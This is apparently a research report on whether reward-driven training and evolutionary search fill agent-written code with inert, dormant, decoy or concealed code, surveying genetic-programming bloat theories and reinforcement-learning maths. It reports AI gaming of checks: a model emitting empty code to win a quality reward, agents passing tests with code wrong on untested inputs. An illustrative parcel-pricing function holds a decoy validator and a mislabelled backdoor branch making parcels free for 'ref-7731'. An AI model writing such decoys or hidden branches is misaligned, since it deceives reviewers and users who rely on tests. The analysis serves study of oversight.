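# Whether optimization produces inert or hidden code in agent-written programs

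## What inert, dormant, decoy and concealed code are

Surplus code is code that a program does not need for its required behaviour, such as a forgotten variable or a branch that acts only on one particular input. Human programmers have always produced some, and so has genetic programming, which breeds programs by selecting the fitter ones and recombining or mutating them. Early users of genetic programming found that in a long enough run the great majority of the code came to do nothing, as Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recount in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*. Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, and developers now train them by rewarding programs that pass tests. This similarity to genetic programming raises the question of whether optimising for test results also fills agent-written programs with surplus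 code, and whether that code can include functions that stay unseen until something triggers them.

The answer matters because many people now accept code from agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) on the hosting platform GitHub in September 2026. Their share of all pull requests had risen from 17% in March to above 40%. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test,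 and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same change occurred in repositories without agents, so agents are probably not the cause.

A hurried reviewer leans on the tests, and passing tests carry very little information about surplus code.

### One function, five pieces of surplus

Suppose a shop asks an agent for a function that prices a parcel. The fee is 5 euros plus a rate per kilogram, and above 20 kilograms the fixed part rises to 15 euros. The shop also runs an automatic checker that searches every file for a function named `validate_input`. The agent delivers this:

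```python
def validate_input(kg):
    return kg > 0

def shipping_fee(kg, rates, note=""):
    is_bulky = kg > 10
    try:
        rate = rates["standard"]
    except KeyError:
        rate = 2.0
    if kg > 20:
        return 15 + rate * kg
    if kg > 50:
        return 40 + rate * kg
    # trim stray spaces from the delivery note
    if note == "ref-7731":
        return 0.0
    return 5 + rate * kg
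```

The shop's two tests check that, at a rate of 3 euros, a 2-kilogram parcel costs 11 euros and a 30-kilogram parcel costs 105 euros. Both tests pass, but they would also pass with a four-line function body.

**Inert code** never affects a program's output, either because it never runs or because its result has no effect. The variable `is_bulky` is inert because the program always computes it but never uses it. The branch for parcels above 50 kilograms is also inert, because the function has already returned at the 20-kilogram check for every such parcel. No test that compares outputs can detect either one. A test can, however, show that an unreachable branch is a mistake. If the shop had wanted a third price band, a test with a 60-kilogram parcel would have failed.

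**Dormant code** has no effect in the tests but would act on some other input or in some other setting. The example here is the guard that falls back on a rate of 2 euros if the table has no standard rate. Most dormant code is harmless like this guard, and whether it is surplus depends on how much the specification covers. The two tests don't check the fallback. A third test with an empty rate table would trigger it, and somebody would then have to decide whether 2 euros is the right answer.

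**Decoy code** is inert code that is present because an automatic checker looks for it. For example, a checker may approve a file because it contains a function named `validate_input`, even though nothing in the project calls that function and no input is ever validated. The tests pass with or without it. Similar filler does appear when a score measures only form. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a model that learned to emit empty code or comments when its training rewarded only code quality.

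**Concealed code** is code whose function is misstated or omitted by its names, its comments or the agent's report. According to its comment, the last branch tidies a delivery note, but it actually makes the parcel free for anyone who supplies the right reference. The branch is also dormant, and code can be both because dormancy depends on what the code does and concealment on how someone has described it. Concealment doesn't require intent to deceive, so code with a comment that a later edit made inaccurate would qualify. A test would trigger the branch only if it used the exact string `ref-7731`, and even then it would reveal the wrong price but not the misleading comment.

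Programmers often add a coverage tool, which records the lines that run during the tests. In this example it would list the body of `validate_input`, the fallback rate, the 40-euro line and the free-parcel line as never executed, and count `is_bulky` as covered. The list would not distinguish between a sensible precaution, an oversight, a decoy and a back door. Deleting each piece and rerunning the tests would not distinguish them either. The tests pass after each of the five deletions, even though deleting the guard makes the program crash whenever the rate is missing.

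The established term "dead code" is of limited help because it has no single meaning. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) compares the definitions in several safety standards. In MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for the C language, dead code runs but has no effect, which fits `is_bulky`. In the aviation standard DO-178C, dead code is present because of a development error and cannot run in any operational configuration, which fits the 50-kilogram branch. Both count as inert code in this report.

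The same paper explains that it is possible to prove a program contains no unreachable code, but not, in practice, that it contains no code that runs without effect. Tests of the whole system prove the first if they execute every statement. Tests of single functions are not enough, because a unit test that calls `validate_input` directly would mark this decoy as covered although the program never uses it. To prove the second, an auditor would have to show, for every combination of operations in the program, that deleting the combination changes the behaviour on some input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Tools therefore catch only some cases. *DCE-LLM* (2025), which describes a language-model tool for removing dead code, notes that static analysers (programs that inspect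 code without running it) can miss an unreachable branch when recognising it requires working out whether a condition can ever hold.

Some of this code is worth keeping. Bagnara and colleagues defend code that has no effect when it comes from a sensible abstraction, such as adding an offset that happens to be zero in the current configuration. But clutter makes programs harder to audit. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) cites experiments in which dead code made programs harder to understand, and harder to maintain for developers unfamiliar with them, as auditors of agent-written code usually are.

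### Three processes that select programs by score

Genetic programming evolves computer programs. It starts with a population of random programs, often in the form of expression trees, and makes new ones by swapping branches between two parents or changing a branch at random. A fitness function measures how close each program's outputs on example data come to the desired ones, and fitter programs get more offspring. Banzhaf and Bakurov distinguish the genotype, the structure that the genetic operators change, from the phenotype, the part that determines behaviour. Fitness depends only on the phenotype, so an expression such as *x* + (*y* − *y*) scores the same as *x*, and offspring can inherit the useless subtraction with the rest of the code.

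An intron, a term borrowed from genetics, is a stretch of code that does not affect fitness. Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. An intron is not necessarily inert in the strict sense. Banzhaf and Bakurov's method for removing ineffective code compares the outputs of subtrees on the training examples, but two subtrees that agree on all of those examples may still differ on other data. Code that looks like an intron during evolution may therefore be dormant afterwards.

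Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes a language model instead of a program. The model has first learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a vast body of text, an objective that Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe as statistical mimicry. In the next stage it attempts programming tasks, often several times each. A program computes a reward for every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable. One common algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual reward for a program *C* and a test suite *T* of inputs *I*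 with correct outputs *O*. In slightly simplified notation:

*R*(*C*, *T*) = 1 if Exec(*C*, *I*) = *O* for every pair (*I*, *O*) in *T*, and 0 otherwise.

Exec(*C*, *I*) is the output of *C* on input *I*. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the candidate program to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns a reward of 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they do not. Length, unused variables, misleading comments and behaviour on untested inputs do not affect the reward, and slowness matters only past the limit. The full parcel function and its four-line equivalent would both earn 1.0. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a model can earn such rewards with code that is wrong on untested inputs.

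Reinforcement learning discards the code from each attempt and keeps only the model's weights, which carry a tendency to write certain kinds of code. An explanation of bloat that relies on parent programs passing useless code to their offspring therefore doesn't apply directly, because these programs have no offspring. It would have to explain instead how training reinforces a habit of writing useless code.

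Evolutionary coding agents are closer to genetic programming. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines them by four parts: a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that propose changes, and a search procedure that picks the programs and context for the next round. The paper traces the approach to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. As in genetic programming, the program text varies, but the changes come from a language model trained on a great deal of human code, which can delete a line because it is useless. A new version usually starts from the text of an earlier one, so surplus code can persist across versions.

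The instructions for one such system, *AgenticEvolve* (2026), describe an evaluator that scores a single file, `program.py`, and returns one fitness value for selection along with other metrics. The evaluator never scores a second file, which holds the model's experiments. The archive keeps every version and maintains a grid of the fittest program for each combination of chosen features. Program length directly affects which programs occupy the grid only if the task's designer makes it part of the fitness or one of those features.

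### Three possible causes

Surplus code like that in the parcel function has three possible explanations. The model may have picked up the habit from human code in its training data. Training may have reinforced the surplus code because attempts that contained it earned higher rewards. Or the surplus code may have survived training because attempts with and without it earned the same reward. The last two explanations are easy to confuse, but they predict different trends. Surplus code that raises the reward will become more common as training continues, while the amount of surplus code that doesn't affect the reward will drift or follow whatever else is changing.

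Some evidence already suggests that models inherit untidiness in general from their training data. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, ran a static analyser over about 450,000 Python functions from a dataset widely used by developers of code models, and it flagged more than 200,000 "smells", or signs of poor design. When the researchers fine-tuned two models on a cleaned version of the dataset, smells in the generated code fell by 79.6% and 83.1%. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) also attributes smells to the training data, though its evidence is weaker because it shows only that smells in generated code correlate closely with those in human code. For inert code, there is little evidence. Xue and colleagues counted 10,509 cases of commented-out code in the human dataset but only 458 of dead code, and their tally for 3,000 functions from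 three models lists neither. Training data may well explain bad names and tangled conditions better than it explains code that does nothing.

Genetic programming can show whether introns arise without being inherited from human code, because it starts from random programs. For language models, the basic comparison is of the same model on the same tasks before and after training with a reward. The reward cannot have caused surplus code that the model was already writing before that training, but it may have caused any increase afterwards.

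*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) compares an open NVIDIA model before and after training, using identical tools and settings. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. An attempt earned the reward only if every hidden test passed. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the share of attempts in which the model wrote its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6%. The reward did not count such files. The share probably rose because a model that tests its work catches more errors before it submits, so the reward favoured extra code indirectly. This does not show that the finished programs contained surplus code, because the figure covers files the model created, whether or not they survived. In the example that Mehta and Chen describe, the model deleted its test once it had passed.

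A before-and-after difference can also mislead, because training may change a model for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. To control for such effects, researchers can train a third version of the model in the same way, but with a reward that carries no information. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports such a comparison for how often models use code in answers to logic puzzles. Correct rewards made a Qwen model use code less often, whereas random rewards and rewards for format alone had no significant effect, which ties the change to correctness.

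Reward can also amplify inherited habits. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a small model began by writing 62% of its solutions in the style of one training dataset and 28% in the style of another. Reinforcement learning shifted it almost immediately to the less common style, which performed better in that case. If a successful style happens to include redundant checks or unused helper functions, training will make those more common too, even though they contribute nothing to the reward. Distinguishing such code from code that helps requires an intervention, such as removing the surplus from successful programs and scoring them again, or adding a penalty for it. In *BitsAI-Fix* (2025), a system for repairing style violations, reinforcement learning with a direct penalty on unnecessary edits reduced redundant changes. If a penalty like that removes surplus code and the pass rate holds, the code was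 not helping the programs pass.

A trained model solves harder problems than it did before, and these tend to need longer programs with more room for clutter. A fair comparison of the model before and after training should also, then, use only tasks that both versions solve, and count surplus lines as a share of each program. Evolutionary coding agents typically search without changing the model's weights, so their evolved programs should be compared with those the same model writes for the same task without search.

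## Why evolved programs fill with code that does nothing

Many of the evolved programs in John Koza's first book on genetic programming (1992) contained pieces he could delete without changing the results. Koza capped the depth of his program trees and routinely cleaned up the final programs. In 1994, Peter Angeline named the useless pieces introns. *Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming* (Silva and Costa, 2009) reviews six main theories of why programs bloat. Several overlap, and none has displaced the others. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Kocherovsky and Banzhaf, 2025) still cites several theories and identifies protection from damage as a prominent one.

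### How much of an evolved program does nothing

Researchers measure inert code by removing pieces of a program and checking whether its outputs change. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf evolved sequences of arithmetic instructions to match a polynomial at ten test points. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counted the original as an intron if all ten outputs stayed the same. The remaining instructions made up the program's effective length. Fitness improved throughout the run, while the average effective length fell and stayed small and the total length eventually grew exponentially. The method misses instructions that cancel each other, such as adding one to a variable and then subtracting it, because replacing either one alone changes the output.

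The share of surplus code varies widely between experiments. Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved expression trees for five real-world prediction problems over 100 generations. Removing the code that had no effect on the training data made the trees two to three times smaller, so between half and two-thirds of an average tree was surplus. Merging subtrees with merely similar outputs made the trees 10 to 20 times smaller, but the best programs then performed worse, so some of the additional code removed had been useful.

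Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, found far higher shares of inert code in much longer runs. The task was a small logic problem with six inputs, where two inputs determine which of the other four the program should output. In generation 400, a typical tree had 15,495 instructions, and only 111 of them affected the output. By generation 4,000, the largest tree had 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the entire population occupied only 721 positions.

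Langdon tested every program on all 64 possible inputs, so any code that had no effect in the tests had no effect on any input. Most tests are less complete. Nordin and Banzhaf therefore distinguish global introns, which are inert on every valid input, from local introns, which are inert on the tested inputs but may affect others. Suppose the tests cover only the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program that returns *x*·*x* when *x* is below 4, and 0 + 0 otherwise, passes all four tests. The 0 + 0 is a local intron because it never runs in the tests but makes the program return 0 for every larger number.

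### Theories that blame introns

The simplest explanation is Walter Tackett's theory of hitchhiking. When crossover, the swapping of branches between two parents, copies a useful piece of code into another program, it also copies any useless code attached to it. The theory predicts that programs will grow faster under stronger selection, because successful code spreads faster, and won't grow if the system picks parents at random. It accounts for the persistence of useless code better than for its rising share, since a copy of the useful piece without the useless code should spread just as fast.

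One explanation for the rise in inert code is defence against crossover, the random swapping of code between programs. Langdon notes that Tackett credited the idea to Andrew Singleton, and many others developed it. Most swaps damage a working program, but a swap that lands in an intron, a piece of code that does nothing, is harmless. A program with many introns therefore has more working offspring. This helps it spread late in a run, when improvements are rare and success depends on producing offspring that work as well as their parents.

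Nordin and Banzhaf turned this argument into a formula. Let *P*(*t*) be the share of the population that consists of copies of a given program in generation *t*, *f* its fitness and *f̄* the population's average fitness. If selection is proportional to fitness, the expected share in the next generation is roughly

*P*(*t* + 1) ≈ *P*(*t*) · (*f* / *f̄*) · (1 − *p*_c · (*C*_e / *C*_a) · *p*_d).

Here *p*_c is the probability that a program undergoes crossover, *C*_e is the size of its active code, *C*_a is its total size, and *p*_d is the probability that crossover within active code lowers the program's fitness. The ratio *C*_e / *C*_a is the chance that a random crossover point falls in active code. The last factor is therefore the fraction of copies that crossover leaves unharmed. Multiplying it by *f* gives what Nordin and Banzhaf call effective fitness.

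If a program has 20 active nodes and no inert ones, the crossover rate is 0.9, and a hit on active code does damage with probability 0.75, the fraction of its copies that crossover leaves intact is 1 − 0.9 · 1 · 0.75 = 0.325. Adding 60 inert nodes lowers the ratio of active to total nodes to 20/80 and raises that fraction to about 0.83. The longer program therefore leaves more than two and a half times as many intact copies, although both programs give identical outputs. It would even leave more intact copies than a 20-node program with twice its raw fitness, because half of 0.83 is more than 0.325.

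The program can gain further protection by adding inert code or shrinking its active code. Another 60 inert nodes would raise the factor to about 0.90, and so would halving the active code to 10 nodes while keeping the original 60 inert ones. But active code can shrink only so far before the program stops working, whereas inert code can grow without limit. This fits Nordin and Banzhaf's measurements, in which effective length fell before total length grew rapidly. Experimenters can also test the formula's prediction that introns should lose their advantage if adding them no longer lowers the chance of a hit on active code.

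Terence Soule proposed a different asymmetry, called removal bias. Suppose a program contains an inert subtree of 5 nodes. A swap inside that subtree can, without harm, remove at most 5 nodes but insert a branch of 50. Offspring that keep their parent's fitness therefore tend to be larger than the parent. Removal bias predicts growth even when the system discards every offspring that is worse than its parents.

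### Theories that do without introns

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that evolved programs can bloat simply because there are more long programs than short ones. A binary tree with one operator has only one possible shape, but a tree with five has 42 and a tree with ten has 16,796, even before counting the choices of operators and inputs. Above a certain size, the proportion of programs that reach a given score hardly changes with length, so long programs with that score far outnumber short ones. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly keeps offspring that score the same as their parents, and the search drifts towards longer programs because most programs with that score are long.

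Langdon and Poli's theory, "fitness causes bloat", is also known as the nature of program search spaces theory. It applies to any search that gradually improves variable-length programs against a fixed scoring function. The extra code usually consists of introns, which do nothing, but in this theory they are a by-product of the drift toward longer programs and do not cause it.

Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, attributed program growth to the shape of program trees. A change near the root of a tree can alter everything the program computes, while a change far from the root usually has little effect. Larger trees have deeper nodes, so their offspring are more likely to undergo a mild change and survive. Deep changes also tend to remove only small branches, which leaves the surviving offspring larger. Under this theory, programs would grow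 even without introns, and useless code would accumulate because large trees have room for it.

Poli, Stephen Dignum and colleagues proposed the newest of the six theories, crossover bias. When two parents swap subtrees, one gains exactly as many nodes as the other loses, so crossover does not change the average size. It does change the distribution of sizes. Dignum and Poli give the distribution towards which repeated crossover pushes a population. For trees whose operators take two inputs, the probability that a tree has *n* operators is

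Pr(*n*) = (1 − 2*p*) · (2*n* + 1 choose *n*) · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹ · *p*ⁿ,

where *p* depends only on the average size of the initial programs. If that average is 29 nodes, *p* is 0.4. The formula then gives 12% of the population as single nodes with no operator, and about a third as trees of seven nodes or fewer. Programs this small can rarely solve anything. If selection rejected all trees of up to seven nodes, the average size of the remaining parents would be about 42 nodes instead of 29. Crossover then produces a new crop of tiny programs, selection rejects them again, and the average keeps rising.

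This theory led to the unexpected prediction that size limits, the most obvious remedy for bloat, speed up growth early in a run. According to Silva and Costa, this happens because a limit pushes the population towards the skewed distribution with many tiny programs.

### What selection has to do for programs to grow

Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived an equation that all of these theories have to satisfy. Let Φ(*ℓ*) be the share of programs of size *ℓ* in the current population and *p*(*ℓ*) the probability that selection picks a parent of that size. Then

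expected change in mean size = Σ *ℓ* · (*p*(*ℓ*) − Φ(*ℓ*)),

where the sum runs over all sizes. Crossover does not appear in the equation. If the system selects parents in proportion to fitness, *p*(*ℓ*) equals Φ(*ℓ*) times the average fitness of programs of that size, divided by the average fitness of the whole population. Substituting this gives

expected change in mean size = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / *f̄*,

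where Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) is the covariance of size and fitness, which is positive when longer programs tend to score higher. Biologists know the general form of this relation as Price's theorem, and a similar covariance rule applies to reinforcement learning.

For example, take two programs of 10 nodes with a fitness of 1 and two of 30 nodes with a fitness of 2. The average size is 20, the average fitness is 1.5 and the covariance between size and fitness is 5, so the expected average size of the next generation is 20 + 5/1.5, or about 23.3. If all four programs had the same fitness, the expected change in average size would be zero, however much inert code they contained.

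The result holds for symmetric crossover, in which the chance of picking particular crossover points does not depend on which parent comes first. Any length one parent is expected to gain is then offset by an equal expected loss in the other. An operator that adds more code than it deletes breaks this assumption and can lengthen programs even without selection. A language model that edits a program may well add more code than it deletes.

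The equation explains bloat only when combined with a reason why longer programs score higher on average. Defence against crossover provides such a reason. Crossover damages the offspring of lean programs more often, so the population ends up with many damaged short programs and many intact long ones, and the next round of selection favours the long ones. A long program and a short one that work equally well still have the same score, but length and score now have a positive covariance across the population.

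### Experiments that test the theories

Tackett, and later several other researchers, removed selection by picking parents at random and found no bloat. Tackett also found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection. These results rule out explanations based on the genetic operators alone, such as Lee Altenberg's suggestion that programs grow because crossover can always add code but cannot shrink a program below its minimum size. The results are less useful for choosing between the six main theories, since all six depend on selection.

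Other experiments made crossover less destructive. Soule and James Foster kept an offspring only if it was strictly better than its parents, and otherwise put the parents back. Growth fell sharply, as the defence theory predicts. Soule then also accepted offspring that were as good as their parents. Programs grew substantially again, although less than with standard crossover. Since neither version let harmful changes through, Soule concluded that defence could not be the only cause and proposed removal bias as a second. Luke objected that the strict rule might have stalled evolution by copying so many parents. Silva and Costa point out that the strict version improved fitness faster than standard crossover and produced much less growth, which counts against that objection.

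Luke also tested the defence theory directly, in an experiment that distinguished two kinds of intron. Inviable code can never affect the program, however it is changed, because the program never runs it or ignores its result. Unoptimised code is redundant but still connected to the output, so replacing one *y* in *x* + (*y* − *y*) with another variable would change the result. Luke's system marked all inviable code and barred crossover from it, so that harmless swaps could no longer happen there. Silva and Costa report that inviable code fell significantly, but the trees kept growing, in some cases faster than before, because unoptimised code took its place. Smith and Harries had similarly found in 1998 that removing introns slowed growth without stopping it. Protection by inviable code therefore explains at most part of the growth in trees.

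Programs that are simple lists of instructions give the defence theory stronger support. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) simulated agents that foraged on a grid, each controlled by a program of up to 27 instructions. Agents reproduced by copying themselves with occasional mutations, without crossover. In one setting, agents died after executing two instructions, so any later instructions never ran. A two-instruction program, "reproduce, then move", dominated for 20,000 generations. Then longer and longer versions displaced it, even though they ran the same two instructions.

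Longer programs had an advantage because of how the simulation applied mutations. Each new program had a 1/30 chance of receiving a single mutation at a random position. In a two-instruction program, that mutation always hit working code, but in a 27-instruction program it did so only about once in 13 times. Stevenson then gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, so extra instructions no longer made mutations less likely to hit the two that mattered. The longer programs lost their advantage, as the effective-fitness formula predicts.

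Stevenson's simulation also shows how quickly selection can remove surplus code that slows a program down. In the other settings, useless instructions used up some of the few steps an agent could take per turn, so selection eliminated the programs that ran them, and only code that never ran could accumulate.

Changing how the system stores what it has learned can prevent bloat altogether. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag replaced the population of parents with a table of weights, one for each rule in a grammar that lists the ways to build an expression. In every generation the system writes 500 new programs, choosing rules with probabilities set by these weights. It then slightly raises the weights of rules that appear in the two best programs and lowers those of rules in the two worst. Only the weights pass to the next generation,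 which makes this method more like reinforcement learning than ordinary genetic programming is.

Ratle and Sebag ran both methods for 2 million evaluations on a problem from materials science. With standard genetic programming, the average program size dropped briefly and then rose exponentially until the end of the run. With the grammar, it stayed almost constant, and the better of two versions found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs. The grammar method also capped the depth of every program, but populations under a cap usually grow until they reach it, so the cap alone would not explain a constant average. More likely, the average stayed constant because no program had to survive crossover and because the weights, rather than the number of possible long programs, determined how often long programs appeared.

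In Langdon's long runs, programs reached a stage where almost nothing was left to drive their growth. After a few hundred generations, every program in a typical run had a perfect score. Most of the useless code sat beneath subtrees whose output never changed. For example, if one input of an OR is always true, the OR always returns true, and nothing beneath its other input matters. After those first few hundred generations, 99.6% of offspring differed from their parents only in code beneath such a constant subtree. On average, fewer than two of these offspring per generation, in a population of 500, lost any fitness.

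With so few failures, the average program size fell as well as rose, in what Langdon describes as an apparently random walk. The covariance equation predicts this for a population in which every program scores the same. But 90% of the failed offspring had smaller-than-average parents, and removing these few failures was enough to keep programs growing over thousands of generations.

Langdon proposed a limit to this process. In a population of 500 trees with about 497 effective nodes each, random crossovers hit effective code less than once per generation when the trees exceed 500 × 497, or about 250,000 nodes, so selection has nothing to act on. For a population of 50, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 25,000 nodes. In ten runs with a population of 50, over as many as 100,000 generations, the average tree size had a median of 42,507 nodes. The limit is loose, since individual trees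 grew to millions of nodes before shrinking again.

Experiments by Banzhaf and Bakurov suggest that bloat depends more on how much damage the operators do than on which operator does it. The researchers expected more bloat when crossover was frequent, but trees grew larger when mutation was frequent and crossover rare. They attribute this to mutation being more destructive than crossover on these problems. This fits a broader version of the defence theory, in which introns protect against any kind of disruption.

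### Parsimony pressure

The standard remedy, parsimony pressure, subtracts a length penalty from each program's fitness. A program *x* of length *ℓ*(*x*) then has an adjusted fitness of *f*(*x*) − *c* · *ℓ*(*x*), where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. If *c* is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, selection favours tiny programs that do nothing useful. In one of Nordin and Banzhaf's runs, a moderate penalty removed the introns completely, but the population never reached an optimal solution.

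According to the covariance equation, average program size stays constant if adjusted fitness has no covariance with size, which requires *c* = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / Var(*ℓ*), where Var(*ℓ*) is the variance of program size. Poli and McPhee recalculated this value in every generation and kept the average size close to a target over runs of 500 generations. In the example of four programs above, the variance is 100, so *c* is 0.05. All four programs then have an adjusted fitness of 0.5, and growth stops. But the better programs also lose their entire advantage, because they were the longer ones and the penalty depends only on length, whether or not the extra code helps solve the problem.

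For the same reason, parsimony pressure does not distinguish harmful dormant code from useful dormant code. Nordin and Banzhaf recommend it partly because it could remove local introns like the 0 + 0 branch, which makes the program fail on new inputs. But in the parcel function from the previous section, it would favour deleting both the unused variable and the guard against a missing rate.

Limits on size or depth are the main alternative. In many implementations, an offspring that exceeds the limit is replaced by a copy of its parent. This favors parents close to the limit, so the population fills with programs of nearly the maximum size. Silva and Costa instead let the limit rise or fall with the best solution found so far. On four test problems, the versions that limited depth reached similar fitness to the standard method with significantly smaller trees.

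### Whether introns help later adaptation

Removing introns could do more harm than good if they are useful to evolution. Angeline took this view from the start and warned against suppressing them. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf describe a belief that introns help by giving mutation and crossover extra material to work on. Stevenson suggests that long stretches of unused instructions could later mutate into something complex and useful, but the simulation did not test this. Banzhaf and Bakurov compare introns to non-coding DNA, which biologists once dismissed as junk and later found to contain sequences that switch genes on and off.

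The experimental evidence on whether introns help the search is mixed. Silva and Costa cite results in which introns made the effective part of a program shorter and simpler when crossover was destructive. Deliberately inserting introns generally helped with linear programs but usually made the search worse with trees. Ratle and Sebag cite earlier work in which pruning introns in every generation significantly reduced performance, and they designed their own experiment to test whether introns are valuable in themselves. If they were, the grammar method, which has no crossover, should either have produced introns or have performed much worse without them. It did neither, which suggests that introns are useful mainly as protection from crossover.

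Banzhaf and Bakurov note that introns that protect a program from damage also make it harder to improve. When nearly every change lands in useless code, the program rarely gets better or worse. None of these experiments clearly shows an evolved program turning its introns into a new and useful function, so the idea that introns serve as a reserve for later adaptation remains largely conjecture.

### Which theories survive

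Silva and Costa observe that every theory depends on the search for fitness, and the experiments with random selection support this. The evidence supports the individual theories to different degrees and for different kinds of program.

The theory that inert code protects programs against disruption is well supported for linear programs, where Stevenson could remove this advantage by changing how mutations were applied. But protection may not be the main cause when linear programs evolve with crossover, because Markus Brameier and Banzhaf traced most growth in these programs to crossovers that left fitness unchanged. Luke's marking experiment shows that the theory is insufficient for trees. Removal bias has better support in trees, including a finding by Soule and Robert Heckendorn that the damage from a crossover increases with the size of the branch it removes but hardly depends on the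 size of the branch it inserts. Luke's theory of modification depth explains the same pattern without assuming any inviable code, so it may replace removal bias as the more general explanation. Hitchhiking is still a plausible account of how introns spread, but it does little to explain why programs keep getting longer.

Crossover bias has strong mathematical and experimental support, and Langdon's long runs matched the distribution of tree sizes it predicts fairly well. But it applies only where programs swap subtrees, so it cannot explain the bloat in Stevenson's simulation. "Fitness causes bloat" has the widest scope, because it requires only programs of variable length, a fixed scoring function and many long programs that score as well as short ones. These conditions are not sufficient, though. Ratle and Sebag's system met all three and did not bloat, because it wrote each new program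 from learned probabilities instead of randomly altering an old one.

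## What the mathematics of reinforcement learning predicts

Reinforcement learning passes on weights instead of programs, like Ratle and Sebag's grammar system, which did not bloat. Whether useless code spreads in training depends on how a reward for a whole program changes the probability of one coding habit within it. A short calculation gives an approximate answer.

### The covariance rule

Let *y* be a program that the model might write, and let π_old(*y*) and π_new(*y*) be its probabilities before and after a training update. The advantage *A*(*y*) measures how much better the program scored than the model's average attempt at the same task. Theorists often idealise the update as a reweighting, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write out for single tokens. For whole programs it takes the same form:

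π_new(*y*) = π_old(*y*) · exp(*η* · *A*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where *η* is the step size and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let *z*(*y*) be any feature of a program, such as its length, or a 1 if it contains a redundant guard and a 0 if it doesn't. The average of *z* after the update is

E_new[*z*] = E_old[*z* · exp(*ηA*)] / E_old[exp(*ηA*)].

For a small step, exp(*ηA*) is close to 1 + *ηA*. Substituting this and dropping the terms in *η*² leaves

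E_new[*z*] − E_old[*z*] ≈ *η* · Cov(*z*, *A*).

A feature becomes more common if programs that have it tend to score above average, and rarer if they tend to score below.

This formula has the same form as the size equation from genetic programming, in which the expected change in average program size is Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / *f̄*. With exp(*ηA*) as the fitness *f* and *z* as the size *ℓ*, the two agree exactly, before any approximation. Both are cases of Price's theorem, as *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) showed for the size equation. *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem* (Langdon and Poli) found that the covariance between a gene's frequency and fitness in the first few generations could predict the course of a run. None of these papers applies the rule to surplus code in language models, so that application is an inference from the formula.

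Suppose 40% of a model's programs for some task contain a redundant guard. If programs with and without the guard pass equally often, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 40%. If 60% of programs with the guard pass and 50% of those without it do, the overall pass rate is 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.54. If the advantage is the reward minus this average, the covariance is 0.4 · 0.6 − 0.4 · 0.54 = 0.024. An update with *η* = 0.1 then raises the guard's share to about 40.24%.

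On this one task, the guard's share soon stops growing, because repeated reweighting ends when every program passes. By then the share has reached the guard's original share among passing programs, 0.24 / 0.54, or about 44%. It can rise further only if the habit carries over to tasks that the model still fails, which is possible because the same weights produce all the programs.

Training can make the guard more common even if the guard does not help. Suppose half of the attempts are careful, and 66% of these pass and 60% contain the guard. The other half are hasty, and 42% of these pass and 20% contain the guard. Within each half, the guard makes no difference to the result, so deleting it from the finished programs would not change any test result. Yet across all attempts, 40% contain the guard, and 60% of those pass, compared with 50% of the others, as before. Training therefore makes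 the guard more common because careful attempts include it more often.

### How well the rule fits experiments

Researchers have not yet published the most direct test, a count of inert code before and after training on ordinary programming tasks, but they have tracked other patterns in models' output. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) counted how often models answering mathematics problems wrote Python, which they could not run. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest, so writing code had a positive covariance with correctness. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but got only 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of the rest.

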